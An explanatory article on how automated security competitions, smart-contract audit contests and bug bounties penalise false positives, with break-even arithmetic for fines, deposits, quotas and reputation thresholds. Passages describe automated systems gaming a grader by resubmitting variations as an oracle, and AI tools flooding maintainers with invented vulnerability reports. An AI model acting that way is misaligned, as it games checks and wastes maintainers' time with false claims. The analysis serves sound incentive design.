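# Scoring rules that penalise false positives in automated security competitions

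## What these competitions ask for and why guesses are cheap

An automated security competition is a contest between programs that search other software for exploitable flaws and try to repair them without human help. The organisers choose the target software, usually plant some flaws in it, let the entrants' programs run for a fixed time and award points for what they find and fix. The best-known recent example is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA calls programs that find, prove and repair vulnerabilities in this way cyber reasoning systems. Such programs can also produce thousands of wrong answers, so the organisers have to decide whether and how much to penalise them.

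Forty-two teams entered AIxCC, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of several finalist teams and of the company that organised the contest, describes the format. The seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The final had 48 scored challenges, each a version of a real open-source project in C or Java, with 63 planted vulnerabilities in total. In 32 challenges, a system received a proposed code change and had to find any flaws it introduced; in the other 16, it had to search the whole code base. Several challenges contained no planted flaw, and the systems were not told which. The top three teams won a total of $8.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

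A system could send four kinds of submission. One, the SARIF assessment, responds to an alert from the organisers. These alerts use the SARIF file format and resemble the output of a static-analysis tool, which looks for flaws by reading code without running it.

| Submission | What the system sends | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | An input that makes the target program crash or trip a safety check | 1 to 2 |
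| Patch | A change to the source code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF assessment | A verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", on an alert | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement that a given proof, patch or alert concern the same vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

In the first three rows, the lower figure is the score for a correct answer submitted at the last minute, and a wrong answer scores zero. Only a bundle can subtract points directly. The range of −7 to 7 comes from Zhang and colleagues, but under the formula in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the three points for including an alert are not counted in a wrong bundle, which would make the minimum −4.

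### One flaw, from discovery to score

For example, the organisers planted a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed the planted code in *AIxCC curl details* (2025), after the final. One change added code that copies the value of the X-Powered-By header from a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer. A longer value runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites adjacent memory. The organisers called the overflow trivial in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*.

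A system receives the curl source and the change. A language model reading the change might well flag the copy as suspicious, but that is only a guess. To score for discovery, the system has to build an input, here a fake server reply with an X-Powered-By value longer than 64 characters, and feed it to a harness, a small program that passes test data into the target. If curl crashes, the system sends the input to the organisers, whose servers run it again. To score for repair, it sends a patch, which is a change to the source code. One of the two fixes in the organisers' notes limits the copy to 64 bytes. The organisers apply the patch, rebuild curl and run its functional tests. After the deadline, they also replay every crashing input that they or any of the teams produced for that flaw, and the patch has to prevent all of those crashes.

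The points depend on speed. DARPA multiplies the full value of a proof or patch by

$$\tau = 0.5 + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}}$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that the system submits the proof with 90% of the time left and the patch with 80%. The proof earns 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 points and the patch 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A bundle that correctly pairs them adds half their sum, 3.65, for a total of 10.95. If the organisers had also sent an alert about this overflow, an immediate correct verdict would add 1 point, and including it in the bundle would add another 3. If the patch does not work, it earns nothing and the bundle subtracts 0.95 points, leaving the system with 0.95 of the 1.9 it earned for the proof. DARPA then multiplies the total for the whole challenge by an accuracy multiplier between 0 and 1, which falls as wrong submissions accumulate.

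### Precision, recall and ways of being wrong

Stenberg found the curl flaws straightforward and thought many current tools would catch them. He suspected the teams' main obstacle was the other issues their tools reported, some valid and some not. One commercial scanner, ZeroPath, had recently reported more than 600 potential issues in curl alone.

A false positive is a submission that the competition's check rejects, whether it claims a vulnerability, a fix or a match. Precision is the share of submissions that are correct, and recall is the share of the existing vulnerabilities that a system reports. Suppose a program contains 10 vulnerabilities and a system submits 8 findings, of which the check confirms 6, each for a different vulnerability. Two are false positives, precision is 6/8 or 75%, and recall is 6/10 or 60%. If the system then submits another 92 guesses and two of them identify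 new vulnerabilities, recall rises to 80% but precision falls to 8%.

Calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws exist, which is a good reason to plant them. The finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, a joint recall of 86%. The total number of unplanted flaws is unknown. DARPA counted 18 discoveries of unplanted flaws in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, but we can't tell from either count how many the systems missed.

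Low precision can come from false claims about the code, such as calling an alert correct when the lines it points to are sound, or from failed proofs of flaws that may be real. In *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), Theori, one of the finalist teams, describes an integer overflow in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP that its system found in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger. The overflow was real, and FreeRDP's developers fixed it after the organisers had taken their copy of the code. An input that failed to trigger it would still have counted as a wrong submission.

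A duplicate finding is correct but adds nothing new. After its scheduling machine ran out of memory, the finalist team Lacrosse's system produced only proofs of a single planted vulnerability, more than 1,200 of them. A naive count of working proofs would have credited them all, but DARPA credited only one per vulnerability.

A program can also use submissions to learn the grader's answers. If the grader immediately reports whether each one passes, the program can skip its own testing and keep sending variations until one does. A question with two possible answers, such as a SARIF verdict, takes at most two tries. Computer scientists call a source of such answers an oracle, and DARPA designed its accuracy rule partly to discourage "brute-force or oracle approaches". A system could revise its SARIF verdict, but only the last version could score, and each earlier one counted as inaccurate.

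### What a guess costs the program that makes it

If an organiser pays an amount *V* for each distinct correct finding and deducts nothing for wrong ones, a finding with probability *p* of being right earns *pV* on average. If it costs *c* to produce and send, submitting it is profitable whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*V*, the break-even probability. When *c* is close to zero, so is this threshold, and the best policy is to submit everything, even findings the system rates as almost certainly wrong. The system in the example above would go from 6 paid findings to 8 by sending its 92 extra guesses, with no penalty for the 90 wrong ones.

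For a person, *c* is rarely close to zero. A researcher who values her time at $50 an hour and needs four hours to write up a suspicion spends $200, so for a $1,000 reward she should want at least a 20% chance of being right. Theori's system used about $0.80 of language-model calls to investigate one suspected backdoor in FreeRDP and write a detailed account of it. For the same reward, its break-even probability is 0.08%, or one correct report in 1,250.

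Part of that $0.80 went on deciding whether the report was a false positive. Theori's system "produces lots of bug reports", and a step costing $0.004 had rated this one for plausibility before the detailed investigation. Where errors carry no penalty, a team has little reason to pay for the detailed investigation unless it helps build the evidence required under the rules. Costs across the whole final were of the same order. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, AIxCC's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said the finalists made 1.9 million language-model queries for $82,000, or a little over four cents each.

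The demand for evidence does make some guesses take more work than others. A system has little need to guess whether a proof of vulnerability works, because it has the harness and can run its input before submitting it. Proofs can also take a lot of work. Theori's system spent about $4.25 and 40 minutes proving the FreeRDP integer overflow in the attempt that succeeded. A patch is harder to be sure of. The system can check that the code builds and that the known crash is gone, but it can't see its rivals' crashing inputs and may not have the functional tests.

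A SARIF verdict needs only one word and a non-blank description. The organisers sent out 13 alerts in the final, 8 of them valid and 5 invalid. A program that immediately answered "correct" to every alert, without reading any code, would have scored about 8 points before the accuracy multiplier. On Carney's scoreboard, five of the seven finalists scored less than that for their assessments. Eight points is small compared with the winner's total of 393, but each additional valid alert would have increased the program's score.

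### Who pays for a wrong report

When a machine does the checking, a wrong submission uses computing time, which the organisers can plan for, and little else. Zhang and colleagues report that building a challenge took between 16 seconds and a little over eight minutes, and that the organisers' servers ran a proof 100 times by default.

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, have no such machine for most of the reports they receive. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* quotes Stenberg's complaint from January 2024 that somebody has to spend time on every security report and that the plausible-looking ones take longest to discard. His project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 but has now stopped. LWN's news item on the decision, *Stenberg*, quotes him on the "serious mental toll" of dealing with worthless submissions. In conference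 slides, he put the problem at 30 to 70% of submissions, though he said the exact rate is hard to assess. He also noted that people write bad reports without AI, but said AI had reduced the effort and expense of abuse.

Patches can cost far more to check than to generate. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, write fixes for the planted vulnerabilities, and the model calls cost $119.53. Of these fixes, 53 passed every automatic check. Experts then spent a person-week reviewing those 53 to determine which were correct, and rejected 20.

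Maintainers may not accept a finding as a vulnerability even when an automated check has confirmed a real crash. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that some of the unplanted flaws AIxCC systems found in real software were not security problems by the affected project's definition. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception when processing a document, so they don't consider an exception a vulnerability. A competition that scores crashes would count such a finding as correct.

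DARPA penalised errors that its own servers could reject for pennies because it wrote the scoring rules with open-source maintainers and contributors in mind. Zhang and colleagues describe the weight of each submission as a measure of the developer time it saves or, when wrong, wastes. Hardly any developer time was wasted during the final itself. The penalty represents the time that similar errors would waste in a project like curl.

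Organisers have three main ways to discourage guessing. A fixed penalty deducts a set number of points for each wrong submission. A per-submission deduction applies to right and wrong submissions alike, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is likely enough to be correct. An accuracy multiplier, which DARPA chose for the AIxCC final, reduces a system's total score as its share of correct submissions falls.

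## Fixed fines for wrong submissions

Under a fixed fine, a system loses no points for withholding a finding, so it scores best by submitting only findings that are likely enough to be right. Teachers have long used the same rule to discourage guessing on multiple-choice tests. Among contests for automated systems, AIxCC uses it to score bundles. So does SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that try to prove other software correct, where one mistake can cancel 16 correct answers.

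### The break-even probability

Suppose that a correct submission earns *v* points and a wrong one loses *f*. Submitting a finding with probability *p* of being right then changes the score, on average, by

$$pv-(1-p)f$$

This is positive when

$$p>\frac{f}{v+f}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. If the finding also costs *c* to produce, in the same units, the break-even probability rises to (*f* + *c*)/(*v* + *f*), but for a program *c* is usually too small to matter.

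The system described earlier sent 92 extra guesses, two of which identified new vulnerabilities. The last column of the table gives its gain or loss from those guesses at four levels of fine.

| Fine for a wrong submission | Break-even probability | Result of the 92 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +2*v* |
| 0.1*v* | 9.1% | −7*v* |
| *v* | 50% | −88*v* |
| 16*v* | 94.1% | −1,438*v* |

A small fine is enough to stop indiscriminate guessing. These 92 guesses become unprofitable once the fine exceeds *v*/45. Higher fines mostly affect findings that a careful reviewer would call plausible. At a fine of *v*, a system should withhold a finding with a 40% chance of being real, and at 16*v* it should withhold even one with a 90% chance. Whether higher fines are worthwhile depends on how much the organiser loses when a real finding goes unreported.

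Read the other way round, the formula gives the fine an organiser needs for a chosen threshold *t*:

$$f=v\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The fine climbs steeply as *t* approaches certainty. A threshold of 50% takes a fine of *v*, 90% takes 9*v*, and 99% takes 99*v*.

Some submissions neither earn nor lose anything. In AIxCC, for instance, a patch that builds but fails the functional tests scores zero and doesn't count against the system's accuracy. If a submission has probability *p* of earning a reward *v*, probability *q* of incurring a fine *f*, and otherwise scores zero, submitting it has a positive expected value when *pv* > *qf*.

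### Rejected characters, examinations and confidence targets

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the rule for machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he allowed the machine to reject a doubtful character instead of naming it, and gave rejections and errors separate penalties. The expected penalty is lowest if the machine names the most probable character only when its probability passes a threshold, which depends on those penalties. If a rejection scores 0, a correct reading *v* and an error −*f*, the threshold is *f*/(*v* + *f*). Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. If the probabilities are correct, Chow's rule gives the lowest error rate for any given rejection rate.

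Examiners call this kind of fine negative marking. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The break-even probability was 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is also the chance of picking the right option blindly, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. A candidate who could rule out one option had a 25% chance with the remaining four, so guessing raised their expected score and the test still rewarded partial knowledge.

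By the same reasoning, a question with two possible answers needs a fine equal to the reward, but only if both answers are equally common. The program that answers "correct" to every AIxCC alert would have been right on 8 of the 13. With one point for each right verdict and a one-point fine for each wrong one, it would still have scored 8 − 5 = 3 points. A fine of 1.6 points would have reduced its score to zero. DARPA set no fixed fine for verdicts and relied on the accuracy multiplier.

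In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to tests of language models. Most such tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If a correct answer earns one point, the break-even probability is then *t*. A test-taker that knows the target can adjust how cautious to be, which it can't do if the grader sets the penalty afterwards.

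Entrants in AIxCC and SV-COMP can work out their own targets because the organisers of both competitions publish the points in advance. Working out a target for AIxCC takes some care.

### Bundles in the AIxCC final

Bundles link submissions about the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain that the stakes for bundles are high because correct links save developers the most time in sorting reports and wrong links waste the most. A maintainer who receives a crash with an unrelated patch might apply the patch and assume the crash was fixed.

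DARPA gives a bundle that contains both a proof and a patch the value

$$\text{value}=0.5\times(\text{proof points}+\text{patch points})+b$$

where *b* is 3 if the bundle also correctly includes an alert and 0 otherwise. A bundle without both a proof and a patch is worth *b* alone, which is 1 for an alert correctly paired with a proof and 2 for an alert correctly paired with a patch. If every pairing is right, the system gains the value. If any pairing is wrong, it loses the value.

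The break-even probability depends on which part of the bundle is in doubt, because a mistake can reduce the value that DARPA deducts. It would be 50% if the gain and loss were equal, but a patch that fails is worth zero, and *b* falls to zero whenever any pairing is wrong. The figures below assume that the system submitted its proof and patch immediately, for 2 and 6 points, and ignore the accuracy multiplier, which counts a wrong bundle as an inaccurate submission.

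| Decision | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair a valid proof with a patch that may not work | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Pair a valid proof with a valid patch that may fix a different flaw | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Add an alert to a bundle that is otherwise correct | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| Pair an alert with a valid proof, without a patch | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The third row compares adding the alert with leaving it out. Without the alert, the bundle is worth 4 points. A correct alert raises that to 7, while a wrong one lowers it to −4, a loss of 8. In the last row, a wrong pairing affects only accuracy, because it makes *b* zero and DARPA therefore deducts zero.

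Systems could also change or delete a bundle until the deadline, and bundling late carried no penalty, because only the proof and the patch lost value with time. A system could therefore leave out a doubtful pairing, run more tests and add it in the last few minutes.

In the final, Zhang and colleagues found 91 of the 99 bundles (92%) correct. Of the 99, 85 paired a proof with a patch and included no alert, and 79 of those were correct. These pairings needed little guesswork because all seven systems could write a patch for a particular crash, then rerun the crashing input to check whether the patch had stopped it. A patch that passed was therefore already matched to its proof.

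Only one of the eight wrong bundles was a true mismatch. In the other seven, the patch failed, so the relevant threshold for most bundles was nearer 20% than 50%. Even Fuzzing Brain, the least accurate team, was well above that, with 8 of its 13 bundles correct. By DARPA's formula, the teams lost at most 11 points in fines for the eight errors, compared with the 317 points they earned from bundles overall.

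We can't tell from the 92% success rate how many bad bundles the fine prevented, since tested pairings would have been mostly right without it. Zhang and colleagues do report that the risk of a penalty led teams to reuse links from their existing work instead of inferring new ones. Alerts, which carried the highest threshold in the table, appeared in only 14 bundles, and three of the seven teams submitted no bundles with one. All ten bundles that combined an alert with both a proof and a patch were correct. We'd expect this pattern if the fine made teams cautious, but some systems may have had no proof or patch that matched an alert.

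### SV-COMP

SV-COMP gives each entrant, called a verifier, a program and a property that the program should have, such as never overflowing a signed integer. The verifier answers True if it concludes that the property holds, False if it finds a violation, or neither if it can't decide. In 2026 the organisers evaluated 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks, allowing up to 15 minutes of processor time for each attempt. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the scoring scheme, which has applied since 2021.

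| Answer | If right | If wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (the property holds) | +2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| False (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 | 94.1% |

A wrong True verdict could lead a developer to release an unsafe program, while a false alarm takes time to dismiss. This is a reasonable argument for doubling the fine for a wrong True. But the reward for a correct True is also doubled, so a True verdict needs to be no more likely to be correct than a False one to be worth submitting.

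If *p* is the probability that the property holds, answering True scores an average of 34*p* − 32 points and answering False scores an average of 1 − 17*p*. Both averages are negative when *p* is between about 6% and 94%. In that range, the verifier should give no answer, just as Chow's rule rejects characters that are too uncertain to classify. If *p* is 50%, answering True loses 15 points on average and answering False loses 7.5.

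The fine matters because most of the available points are for True answers. In 2026, they accounted for 48,413 of the 60,609 points in the maximum overall score for C. Without fines or a requirement for evidence, a program that answered True to every task would collect all 48,413. CPAchecker, a real verifier, scored 27,979. With the fines, the program that always answers True would finish at about −342,000.

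A verifier usually also has to supply a witness, a file that describes its proof or the route to the violation, which separate programs called validators check. The rules in *Reliable and Reproducible Competition Results with BenchExec and Witnesses* (Beyer, 2016) already required a witness for every reported violation, and SV-COMP extended the requirement to proofs in 2017. A right answer that needs a witness now earns nothing unless a validator confirms it, but it isn't fined. If validators confirm only half of a verifier's right answers, its average reward for being right halves and the break-even probability rises from 94% to 97%.

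SV-COMP supports no witness format for proofs on some tasks, including all those on memory safety. A verifier can earn the two points for answering True on these tasks without any supporting evidence, so the fine is the main deterrent to guessing.

Verifiers have long been able to abstain without losing points. In the 2013 contest, Beyer gave zero points for "unknown" and treated timeouts as "unknown" answers. A tool can do well while leaving many tasks unanswered. Goblint, for example, earned all of its 22,673 overall points in 2026 from True answers.

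Errors quickly used up other tools' points. In the software systems category, where the maximum was 7,140, EmergenTheta scored −18 and ESBMC-kind scored 14. ESBMC-kind also scored −70 on a demonstration set of 66 tasks with concurrent programs, although its overall score was 23,964. Another verifier, CSeq, scored −12,677 in one category. The organisers weight scores by the size of each category, so we can't convert these totals exactly into numbers of mistakes, but CSeq's is equivalent to about 400 wrong proofs. The weighting doesn't change the break-even probability, because it scales rewards and fines by the same factor.

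Large fines also make errors in the answer key more damaging. If the organisers have wrongly recorded a sound program as faulty, a verifier that correctly answers True gets −32 instead of +2. SV-COMP lets participants inspect the results and challenge tasks before the scores are final. If the organisers change a task after freezing the set, they do not score that task.

### When a system misjudges its chances

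The break-even rule uses the true probability that a finding is right, but a system has only its own estimate of that probability. A fine can therefore change what the system submits only through that estimate.

When real flaws are rare, a language model's confidence in its flags can easily be far from the share that are right. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw might be, and 10 of them contain one. A model flags 8 of those 10, along with 152 sound places, and gives each flag a 50% chance of being right. It has wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the sound places, but just 8 of its 160 flags, or 5%, are right.

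Suppose the organiser sets the fine at half the reward, which gives a break-even probability of 33%. By the model's estimate, each submission should gain *v*/4, so the system submits all 160, for an estimated gain of 40*v*. It actually earns 8*v* and loses 76*v* in fines, a net loss of 68*v*. The organiser recovers some points but still has to check 152 false reports.

If the system had correctly estimated its chance of being right at 5%, any fine above *v*/19 would have stopped these submissions. Because it estimated 50%, the fine has to exceed *v*, which is 19 times as much. Such a fine would also stop a well-calibrated rival from submitting findings it rates at 45%, even though 45% of them are real. An organiser who raises the fine to restrain an overconfident system therefore loses real findings from well-calibrated ones.

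No finite fine will stop a system from submitting a wrong answer that it rates as certain. A verifier with a mistake in its reasoning can complete a wrong proof and report it with the same confidence as a correct one. Some of the negative scores in SV-COMP may come from such mistakes rather than from gambling, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

Developers can correct for overconfidence if they see their results before the scores count. SV-COMP has a training phase in which the organisers run each tool, share the results with everyone and accept new versions. In 2026, training took 7.5 million verification runs, compared with about 1.1 million for one complete run of the competition. DARPA held three unscored rounds before the AIxCC final and gave each team the data on its own system afterwards.

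If only 5% of the findings that a system rated 50% likely to be real pass the check, the team can lower the estimate or add another test before submission. In the invented example, correcting the estimate alone would make the system withhold all 160 flags, including the 8 real ones. Another test that separated some of the real flaws from the rest would let the system submit the ones it identified. Either correction depends on the practice tasks resembling the scored ones. DARPA used separate challenges for its practice rounds and did not disclose the final's projects beforehand, so a team could measure how often its system had been right but couldn't be sure that the rate would hold in the final.

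## Charges on every submission: fees, deposits and quotas

A competition can penalise false positives by deducting points. A company that runs a bug bounty, paying outsiders to report flaws in its software, has no points to deduct, and someone who has never earned anything from it can ignore a fine. These companies usually restrict submissions instead, by asking for money in advance, capping the number of reports or turning away accounts with a poor record. Competitions can do the same, and some contests for auditing cryptocurrency software have done so.

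### What each charge does to a guess

Suppose a valid finding earns *v* and every submission costs a non-refundable fee *c*. Like the cost of producing a finding, the fee is incurred whether or not the finding is valid, so a submission breaks even when its probability of being valid is *c*/*v*.

If the organiser instead takes a deposit *d* and returns it only when the finding proves valid, the entrant's payoffs are the same as under a fixed fine of *d* for an invalid finding. The entrant breaks even when the probability that the finding is valid equals *d*/(*v* + *d*).

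An organiser can set the same threshold with either a fee or a deposit. For a $1,000 reward and a 20% threshold, the fee is $200 and the deposit is $250.

| Chance that the finding is valid | Average result with a $200 fee | Average result with a $250 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$150 | −$187.50 |
| 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | +$300 | +$375 |
| 90% | +$700 | +$875 |

Both charges stop the same guesses, but the fee takes $175 more from an entrant who is 90% sure. Because the fee also lowers the return on good work, it may lead some people to search less.

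A quota has no fixed break-even probability. With room for *K* submissions, a system does best to rank its findings by expected reward and send the top *K*, so whether a guess is worth sending depends on what it would displace. The system in the running example had 8 findings, 6 of them real, and 92 guesses. Under a quota of 20, it would send all 8 findings and fill the other 12 places with guesses, with no loss to its score. Under a quota of 5, it would have to drop 3 findings, and if it couldn't tell which were real, it would lose about two real flaws. To set the quota well, the organiser needs to know roughly how many good findings each system will have.

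Overconfidence does less harm under a quota than under fines, because a model that doubles all its estimates still ranks its findings in the right order. The model that gave all 160 of its flags a 50% chance couldn't rank them, so under a quota of 20 it would submit, on average, one real flaw and 19 false ones. But the organiser would have 20 reports to check instead of 160.

A reputation threshold admits or pays only accounts whose share of valid submissions stays at or above some level α. An account with *k* valid findings can have up to *k*(1 − α)/α invalid ones, which at a threshold of 20% is four for each valid finding. With 6 valid findings out of 8, the system in the example could submit 22 more wrong guesses and still have 6 out of 30, exactly 20%. Those guesses would carry no penalty, but one more could make it lose everything that depends on the threshold. Entrants with the best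 records can therefore make the most wrong guesses without penalty.

### Little money, many accounts

Break-even calculations rest on the assumption that an entrant can afford to lose the deposit. A researcher with $500 can put down two deposits of $250. If each of her findings has a 50% chance of being valid, she has a one in four chance of losing both deposits. She then couldn't submit a third finding, even though at a $1,000 reward it would gain her $375 on average. A company with $50,000 would submit it. Even a researcher who is always right has to do without her deposit while she waits for a verdict.

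A competition can avoid this by deducting points for each submission, or by giving every team the same allowance to spend on submissions. DARPA gave all seven AIxCC finalists the same cloud and language-model budgets.

Fees and deposits still work when one person opens many accounts, because 92 guesses cost 92 fees however the sender divides them. Quotas and reputation thresholds apply to each account separately, so ten accounts with a quota of 10 can send 100 guesses. A threshold is just as easy to evade, since an account with a single submission has a record of either 0% or 100%. Someone who spread the 92 guesses over 92 new accounts would expect two accounts with perfect records, and could abandon the other 90. Computer scientists call this use of multiple accounts a Sybil attack, and it is a much smaller problem in a contest like AIxCC, where the organisers knew who the finalists were.

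### Audit contests and bot races

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Several companies run contests in which auditors report flaws in these programs for a share of a prize pool, and human judges decide which reports are valid.

One of these companies, Sherlock, used to charge a penalty in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, for invalid issues. Sherlock replaced the penalty with two conditions, set out in *Meeting the Payout Criteria*. An account must have at least two valid issues over its lifetime, and at least 20% of the issues it has submitted in contests from July 2023 onwards must be valid. Sherlock withholds the earnings of an account that fails either condition and pays them in full once the account meets both. The company said it was receiving hundreds of invalid issues in every contest.

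The two-issue condition is meant to stop people from opening many accounts and sending one guess from each. Suppose every guess has a 2% chance of being valid. Ten accounts with one guess each have an 18% chance of at least one valid guess, and without the condition the successful account would be paid. A single account that sends all ten guesses has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least two right, the minimum that satisfies both conditions. The drawback is that Sherlock holds a newcomer's money for her first real finding until she makes another.

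Sherlock gave no figures for invalid issues before and after the change, so we can't tell whether the conditions worked better than the penalty. Sherlock's draft *Potential judging setup* also suggested a 20 USDC deposit from each competitor for each contest. The deposit would make extra accounts expensive, but it wouldn't discourage someone who had already paid from submitting a second guess. Sherlock has since filed its contest rules under a label that calls audit contests deprecated.

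CodeHawks, another contest platform, set a more lenient threshold. Under one version of its *What is a finding?* documentation, an entrant with more than 85% invalid findings is disqualified from the contest and its payout. An entrant with one valid finding can therefore submit up to five invalid ones, and an entrant with two can submit up to eleven. An entrant with no valid findings has no payout to lose, so the rule can't deter a first guess. In its guidance on severity, CodeHawks even advised entrants who were unsure to submit.

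A third platform, Code4rena, at first banned submissions that appeared to be AI-written, then gave automated tools a separate contest. According to Code4rena's *Historical info*, the first hour of each audit was a "bot race", and all the human auditors received the winning bot's report within 24 hours of the audit's start. Any issue the best tools had found was then out of scope and earned nothing. Code4rena set aside up to 10% of each prize pool for the race and said the aim was to produce the highest-quality and most thorough report.

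A bot race doesn't pay operators separately for each guess. An extra finding helps only if it makes the whole report better than its rivals', and a judge who values quality as well as thoroughness may mark the report down for padding. The race also removes the reward for copying a scanner's output into a submission form. A drawback is that a vague entry in the bot's report could make a human auditor's careful proof of the same flaw ineligible. Code4rena now lists bot reports among its deprecated submission types.

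Code4rena's *Awarding* names resistance to Sybil attacks as one of the main aims of its payment formula. For low-risk findings in audits before February 2022, each of the *n* accounts that reported the same finding received

$$\frac{0.9^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

shares of the prize pool. An auditor who alone had found a flaw received one share. If she reported it from two accounts, she would get 0.9 shares in total, and from ten accounts 0.39. But if one other auditor had also found it, she would get 0.45 shares from a single account and 0.54 from two. The formula therefore discouraged duplicate accounts only when nobody else had the finding. It had no effect on wrong guesses, which earned nothing from any number of accounts.

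### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of vulnerabilities. Unlike a competition, it has no fixed set of entrants, no deadline and no list of planted flaws, and people can take their work elsewhere if they dislike the terms. The same break-even arithmetic applies, because bounty hunters also compare the reward with what they would lose by being wrong, but any effects may differ in size. Still, bounties increasingly receive the same kind of submissions as competitions. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes developers who have built fully automated systems for scanning software and submitting reports.

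About a decade ago, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a reputation threshold and a limit on how often each person could submit reports. According to HackerOne's own figures, cited in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016), 54% of submissions were invalid before it began to act in 2015, and around 25% were invalid afterwards. HackerOne credits the two measures together, so we can't say how much each contributed.

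We also cannot tell how many valid reports the rules kept out. If a programme receives 100 reports, 46 of them valid, and the rules keep out none of the valid ones, the invalid share falls to 25% when the number of invalid reports drops from 54 to about 15. If the rules also drive away half of the valid reports, the remaining 23 valid reports and about 8 invalid ones give the same 25%. A programme that publishes only the percentage could therefore be losing half its valid reports without anyone noticing.

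GitHub, which hosts software projects, first tightened its standards in *Raising the bar*, which asks for a working proof of concept and warns that reports in ineligible categories may lower the sender's "Signal", HackerOne's measure of a reporter's record. GitHub (2026) then adopted HackerOne's threshold, making a minimum Signal a condition of its public programme. Reporters below the minimum get up to four initial submissions to establish a record. That is enough for a newcomer with one good finding, but someone who opened 23 accounts could send up to 92 guesses.

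GitHub also changed how much researchers with a good record can earn. For reports from 27 July 2026, the public programme pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while an invitation-only programme pays $1,000 and at least $30,000 respectively. To qualify for the invitation-only programme, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A new account would start again at the lower rates, so researchers have a reason to keep the one they have.

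Curl removed the reward altogether when it ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). The share of reports that its team confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. At 15%, the team read about seven reports for each real flaw, and at 5% it read 20. In May 2025, Stenberg said curl would ban anyone who sent what the team judged to be AI slop, and added, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

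Ending the bounty sets *v* to zero, at least in money, so even a guess that costs a few cents makes a loss. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blames the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". The project also refuses to help researchers collect rewards for curl flaws from anyone else, which would restore the incentive. It still accepts reports, and according to the website CoClaw it returned to HackerOne in February 2026 to receive them. A real finding now earns a researcher no more than a false one, apart from credit and the satisfaction of getting the flaw fixed. We couldn't attribute any improvement in the reports since January to the missing reward alone, because the AI tools people use to find flaws were changing at the same time.

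### Programmes that charge money

In 2002, before Stenberg's complaint, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed an economic remedy in which testers would pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had implemented the idea, because it would keep many hackers from submitting.

The flood of AI-written reports has made charging for submissions more respectable. Bram Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, proposes a deposit of perhaps $100. He argues that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare, because working out a possible attack by hand took far more effort than checking it. Cohen would refund anyone who had made an honest mistake, but would turn the deposit into a fee if people argued too much about what counts as honest. Refunds would avoid discouraging reports of real but uncertain findings, though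 they would also weaken the deterrent for anyone who can make a bad report look like an honest mistake.

The effect of a $100 charge depends heavily on the reward. The table applies the charge to GitHub's public rates, although GitHub does not charge this fee.

| Severity | Reward | Break-even probability with a $100 fee | With a $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | 40% | 29% |
| Medium | $2,000 | 5% | 4.8% |
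| High | $5,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Critical | $10,000 | 1% | 1% |

Under a flat charge, Cohen's 1% report would still roughly break even if it claimed a critical flaw, while a researcher with a 25% chance of having found a minor flaw would do better not to submit it. A charge that rose with the claimed severity would avoid this problem and discourage people from exaggerating how severe a flaw is.

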